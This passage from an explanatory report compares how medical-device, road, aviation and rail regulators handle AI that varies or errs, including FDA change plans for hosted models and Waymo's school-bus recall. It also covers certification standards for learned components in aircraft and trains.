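
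Owens also welcomed the focus on monitoring and considers present standards too loose. Device manufacturers argued the opposite in an earlier consultation. MedTech Dive reports that the trade group AdvaMed warned against "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements and argued that existing quality rules were enough. Another manufacturers' association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances.

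### Planned changes and supplier updates

Normally, a manufacturer needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. Covington dates the first plans to 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan into three parts. For a retinal screening device that will later work with a second camera, they might be:

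1. A description of the change: the software will accept photographs from camera B.
2. A protocol: the manufacturer will test the new version on a stated number of patients, and will release it only if sensitivity and specificity meet stated limits.
3. An impact assessment: a poorer image could hide small bleeds, and the protocol includes enough patients with small bleeds to detect this.

If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. UpDoc's plan, described earlier, works in this way.

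These plans assume that the manufacturer decides when the device changes. When a device relies on a hosted foundation model, the supplier may decide instead. The FDA's 2024 summary refers to its existing policy on off-the-shelf software, under which the manufacturer gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device. At that time, the agency had not authorised any "unlocked" AI device, meaning one whose model keeps changing in use. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* notes that the 2026 paper drops the old distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms. That distinction doesn't fit a hosted model well, because the supplier can replace the model overnight even if each version is frozen.

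The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could protect manufacturers. Innolitics recommends negotiating a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. In 2024 it also proposed rerunning a performance test every night. If the model is deterministic, one changed answer to a stored question shows that something has changed, but not whether the model is worse. If its answers vary, the manufacturer has to compare error rates, and distinguishing 4% from 2% takes roughly 1,140 independent results for each version, as calculated earlier. At 200 new questions a night, collecting the new version's results would take almost six nights, while patients are already using it.

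The discussion paper also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the supplier would give the FDA confidential information about its model, including commitments to announce updates. Manufacturers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose such information. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy addresses the other problem, the time approval takes. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that the bill would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis.

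### European and British rules

Annex I of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to design software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 rely on an older European directive with almost the same requirement for programmable systems.

Neither text defines repeatability or sets a limit on variation. Read strictly, the requirement rules out a chatbot that samples its words at random. But the phrase about intended use can be read as qualifying the requirement, so that a chatbot may vary its wording as long as its medical advice stays the same. This looser reading seems more sensible, since identical wording has no medical value in itself. Even then, it would be hard to defend a model that recommends restarting a blood thinner on three runs and withholding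 it on two.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, though those for medical devices did not yet apply in October 2026. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance in both throughout the system's life. The manufacturer must also declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. This resembles the practice of accepting a known error rate. The article does not clearly require repeatable answers, because overall accuracy can stay constant while individual answers change, as in the five runs on hospital records.

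European and British law requires repeatability but does not prescribe a test for it. The FDA's paper describes tests, such as repeated runs and paraphrased inputs, that it does not require manufacturers to run. A manufacturer that sells in all three markets could use the results of these tests as evidence of repeatability under European and British law, but it would have to choose and justify its own limit on variation.

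The three jurisdictions are closer on planned changes. The AI Act lets a system that keeps learning after release change without a new assessment if the manufacturer specified the changes in the original one. In 2023 the British regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles with the FDA and Health Canada, under which change control plans should be focused and based on evidence. The MHRA's 2022 programme for software reform also includes "Project Ship of Theseus", which covers AI that changes over time. None of these arrangements gives a manufacturer advance approval for a supplier's update that the manufacturer could not describe beforehand.

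## How road, air and rail rules treat variable and fallible AI

Transport engineers usually classify a failure by its cause before they ask how often it happens. For cars, the cause determines which standard applies, and one accident can involve several standards.

### A missed pedestrian under the road standards

Suppose a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian. If the cause was a broken camera cable or a programming mistake that discarded the image, the car malfunctioned and ISO 26262 applies. Engineers use this standard to grade each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could avert the harm. For the highest grade, the target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The standard sets no such target for software, but prescribes methods for preventing and finding design mistakes.

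Now suppose every part worked as designed, but the detector gave a 30% probability that the shape was a person and the software ignores anything below 50%. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, including harm from most perception errors. Engineers look for the weakness (the detector is poor at recognising partly hidden people) and the condition that triggers it (an umbrella at dusk). They can then add a sensor, slow the car down or exclude dusk from the car's operational design domain. They must also search for dangerous situations not yet identified. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criterion and must justify it.

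ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components. Its users look for the cause of the detector's weakness. They might find that only 40 of 200,000 training images show a person with an umbrella in poor light. They would then collect more such images, retrain the detector, and test it on images it has not seen.

UL 4600, an American standard whose principal author was Koopman, concerns the safety case for the whole car. An assessor would check whether the argument that the car yields to pedestrians covers those who are partly hidden. The manufacturer must also monitor the fleet for signs that the argument is wrong. If the safety case assumes that the car fails to detect one pedestrian in 10,000 and the logs show one in 2,000, the case has failed even if nobody has been hurt.

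Non-determinism can make it hard to tell which standard covers a failure. If the image arrived late because another program was using the processor, the miss was arguably a malfunction. But the car may brake normally when engineers replay the data with slightly different timing, and they may never find the cause. None of the four standards specifies how many pedestrians a car may miss.

A newer guidance document covers the design, testing and monitoring of cars that drive themselves without constant supervision, but only in defined conditions. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, the guidance exempts any system already in operation or under development when it appeared, which would include the robotaxis now carrying passengers.

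### What authorities demand before approval

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In Europe and Japan, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The United Nations has been writing common rules for approving automated vehicles.

A UN forum adopted a regulation on automated driving in June 2026. UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force in about a month, but it was still not in force at the end of the year. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect then unless more than a fifth of them object. An official of the UN working party told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

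The UN rules on automated driving systems come in two versions with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and those in the EU, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. The other version, a Global Technical Regulation, is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country in that group decides separately whether to turn it into law.

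Both versions require the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, operate a safety management system that the authority can audit, test the car in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report serious events after release. The drafting group's Japanese co-chair said that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that there is no single performance figure that a car must reach.

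This approach suits learned software, because a manufacturer could train a car to pass any fixed list of tests. But it leaves much to the authority's judgement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers may compare the car with a model of a driver or with expected behaviour, and neither method is preferred. Two manufacturers could therefore judge similar cars against quite different standards of driving. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a car approved by a lenient authority could also be driven in a stricter country.

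The European Union has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The text on EUR-Lex requires a car to be free of unreasonable risk under both "fault" and "non-fault" conditions, which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover respectively. Manufacturers must derive scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and failures. If the car depends on help from a remote operator, the scenarios must include failures of that help. The approval authority verifies the manufacturer's documents through spot checks and tests. If it is satisfied, it treats the remaining risk as acceptable for release, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

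Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is unusually explicit in allowing for imperfect driving. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so an occasional offence doesn't automatically disqualify a car. Ministers must also publish safety principles that aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. The government plans to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027, so the level of risk that counts as "acceptably low" is not yet settled.

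### Robotaxis that usually stopped for school buses

The United States has no type approval for cars, and Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects in cars already on the road, and manufacturers recall cars that turn out to be unsafe.

In Texas, a driver must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025 Waymo's robotaxis sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while children could still be crossing. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars were designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, and with the new predictions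 a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and move off.

The feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before, so a change to one part of the software had exposed a weakness in another. The violations had a systematic cause, and every car with that release was prone to them, although they would have looked random to a bus driver because most of the cars waited properly. The filing therefore lists 3,067 driving systems, with an estimated 100% having the defect.

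NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. In a letter of 3 December (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), it asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a rate. It also asked which measures and criteria Waymo used to judge the system's safety, and what part remote staff played.

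Waymo had noticed an increase in such events in October and found the cause. It installed new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, then decided on 2 December to file a recall. The filing mentions 12 citations linked to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

### Judging a fix for an intermittent failure

Waymo's filing says that validation of the new software was successful, but gives no results. Engineers could have replayed recorded encounters to check that the new software kept the car stopped where the old software had let it move off. Passing this test would be good evidence that they had removed the known cause, but would show much less about other reasons why a car might pass a bus.

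Evidence from the road accumulates slowly. Twelve citations in about seven weeks is 1.7 a week. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would be a 19% chance of a week without a citation. Two such weeks in a row would be fairly good evidence of some improvement, but showing that the rate had fallen by 90% would take about 18 weeks without a citation. School holidays don't count, because the buses aren't running. The calculation also assumes that the number of encounters stays the same and that someone records every violation.

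School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin school district complained that five violations occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the installation wasn't complete until 17 November. But by late January the district had documented 23 violations, and Education Week (2026) reports that they continued after the recall.

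One of the later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The software was right to stop, but it then sent its fallback, a remote assistant in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the rule about priority vehicles would not have prevented this type of failure, which the European scenarios for remote help are meant to cover.

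In November 2026 the agency opened a recall query, a new investigation into whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA states that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026).

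Both statements can be true, and neither gives a rate. If 40 of 100 incidents occurred in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November 2025, and the other 60 in the following 50 weeks, most would have happened after the fix even though the weekly number had fallen by almost three-quarters. Waymo's months without a citation are stronger evidence, even allowing for the summer holidays, if the cars were still meeting school buses as often as before. The recall query has to separate the causes as well as count the incidents, because the software could have improved while remote staff kept making mistakes.

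Waymo's chief safety officer said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers committed the vast majority of Austin's thousands of violations that school year. But people also drive the vast majority of Austin's cars, so these totals don't show who is more likely to pass a given bus. Waymo's safety board considered human violation rates and still decided to recall the software. Even if the cars had been proved safer than human drivers, they would still have had a known defect that the company could correct.

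Restrictions on where or when a car drives are easier to verify than changes in its behaviour, because anyone with the logs can check, for example, whether it entered a freeway. According to NHTSA, Waymo imposed such restrictions in two other recalls in 2026 while it worked on a permanent remedy. It tightened the weather limits on its service after finding that cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and it restricted freeway driving when cars risked entering closed construction zones. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked for a similar restriction, with no robotaxi service while children travelled to and from school. This would have protected the children immediately, without waiting for months of statistics.

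### Aviation software and learned components

DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, assigns software a level based on the worst consequence of its failure. At the highest level, developers trace every requirement to code and tests, and show that the tests exercise every decision in the code.

A neural network can pass the coverage test very easily. Its code consists mainly of loops that multiply and add, so a few images may exercise nearly every line, but its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. DO-178C also has objectives for data files that affect how software behaves, but these assume that someone can state what each value should be. An engineer can check a maximum flap speed against the aircraft's design, but there is no such reference for an individual learned number.

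The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done the most to fill this gap. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI and builds on earlier concept papers, in which EASA added a learning process to the V-shaped development process. In the learning process, developers justify the data, verify the trained model, then verify it again as installed on the aircraft's computer, because rounding on different hardware can alter the results.

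EASA's approach assumes that training ends before approval. The frozen model should then give repeatable outputs if the installed software is also deterministic. Developers must still show that the model is stable when inputs change slightly, and estimate how far its performance in service could fall below its performance on the test data. Since EASA sets no general limit on a network's error rate, the applicant derives one from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft system.

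The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 AI roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA can assess each version of a learned system much as it does other software. A learning system could stop behaving as approved between inspections, so it would need assurance that continues in service. The roadmap doesn't set acceptable error rates.

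The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. Its initial scope is models trained by supervised learning and frozen before deployment. The standard describes a development process and the evidence to collect, but the acceptable error rate is set in the system's safety assessment.

None of this had replaced DO-178C by the end of 2026. Consultation on EASA's proposal closed in February, with a further proposal planned to apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation. The FAA's roadmap has no legal force. The joint standard has missed several target dates, and a manufacturer could rely on it for approval only if the authorities accepted it.

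Even an excellent network falls far short of aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Suppose a camera system misidentifies the runway on one landing in 10,000, and an independent check against satellite navigation catches all but one in 1,000 of those errors. An uncaught error would occur once in 10 million landings. If each one caused a crash and each flight lasted an hour, the crash rate would be 100 times the target. The designers could add another independent check or limit the system to advising the pilots. Early uses are therefore likely to be advisory. The experiments on over-reliance in medicine are a reason to test what pilots do when the advice is wrong.

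### Obstacle detection on trains

Conventional equipment detects which sections of track are occupied, so railway signalling can keep trains apart without AI. A driverless train on an open line must detect a fallen tree or a person on the track, which is harder.

The current European software standard for railways, EN 50716, dates from 2023 and is built around explicit requirements and prescribed development techniques. It provides no established set of techniques for showing that a neural network meets a safety integrity level. Its predecessor, EN 50128, listed AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at every safety integrity level from 1 to 4, though a developer could still use it after documenting the reasons. In practice, a railway can use AI most easily where the safety claim doesn't depend on it.

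The German project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, sought a route to approval for a train whose safety claim depends on AI. From 2022 to 2024, its partners worked on a driverless regional train that would detect obstacles with learned software. They developed methods for testing the models' robustness and uncertainty, and for linking the results to a railway safety case. They also produced a worked example of the safety argument, but the project did not produce a certified train.

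In a separate 2024 analysis, Jan Peleska and colleagues argued that a driverless freight train with such a detector could already be certified if the developer applies UL 4600 and ISO 21448 alongside the railway standards. They calculated that a detector combining several sensors could meet the target for safety integrity level 3 without any single network being that reliable. Level 3 allows between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one in 100 million. But the calculation depends on how independent the sensors' errors are, and fog can make a camera and a laser scanner fail at the same time.

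### How the sectors differ

| | Road | Air | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure rate expected** | No fixed rate for the whole car; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | At most one per billion flight hours for each catastrophic type of failure | For the most critical functions, between one per 100 million and one per billion hours |
| **Fallback** | Stop, sometimes with advice from remote staff | Pilots or a back-up system must keep the aircraft flying | Stop the train |
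| **Evidence accepted** | Safety case, audit, tests and reports from service; in the US, mainly investigation after release | Traceable requirements and tests under DO-178C; rules for learned software still in preparation | Safety case with independent assessment; no established route for learned software |

At 25 miles an hour, the American road death rate used earlier converts to roughly one death per 3.7 million hours of driving. Aviation's target for a single type of catastrophic failure is about 270 times stricter per hour. Part of the difference is justified because one air accident can kill hundreds of people. Regulators also compare each new system with what it replaces. A robotaxi can have fatal accidents and still be safer than human drivers, while a learned component in an airliner or a signalling system replaces equipment that already causes almost no deaths.

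Railways have the best fallback, since a stationary train is usually safe, yet they have no established way to approve learned obstacle detection. The quality of the fallback therefore doesn't explain which sector has moved fastest. One reason rail approval is harder is the distance a train needs to stop. A train travelling at 160 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs almost a kilometre, so its detector has to recognise a person from that far away. A robotaxi at 40 km/h that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres, plus the distance it covers while reacting.

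Cars can stop quickly, but they may stop somewhere dangerous. The UN guidance proposed in another document on GlobalAutoRegs expects a car that abandons its journey to come to a complete halt with the parking brake on, and allows the way it does so to vary with the situation. The car in Austin should have stayed where it was, but it moved because a person told it there was no bus to wait for.
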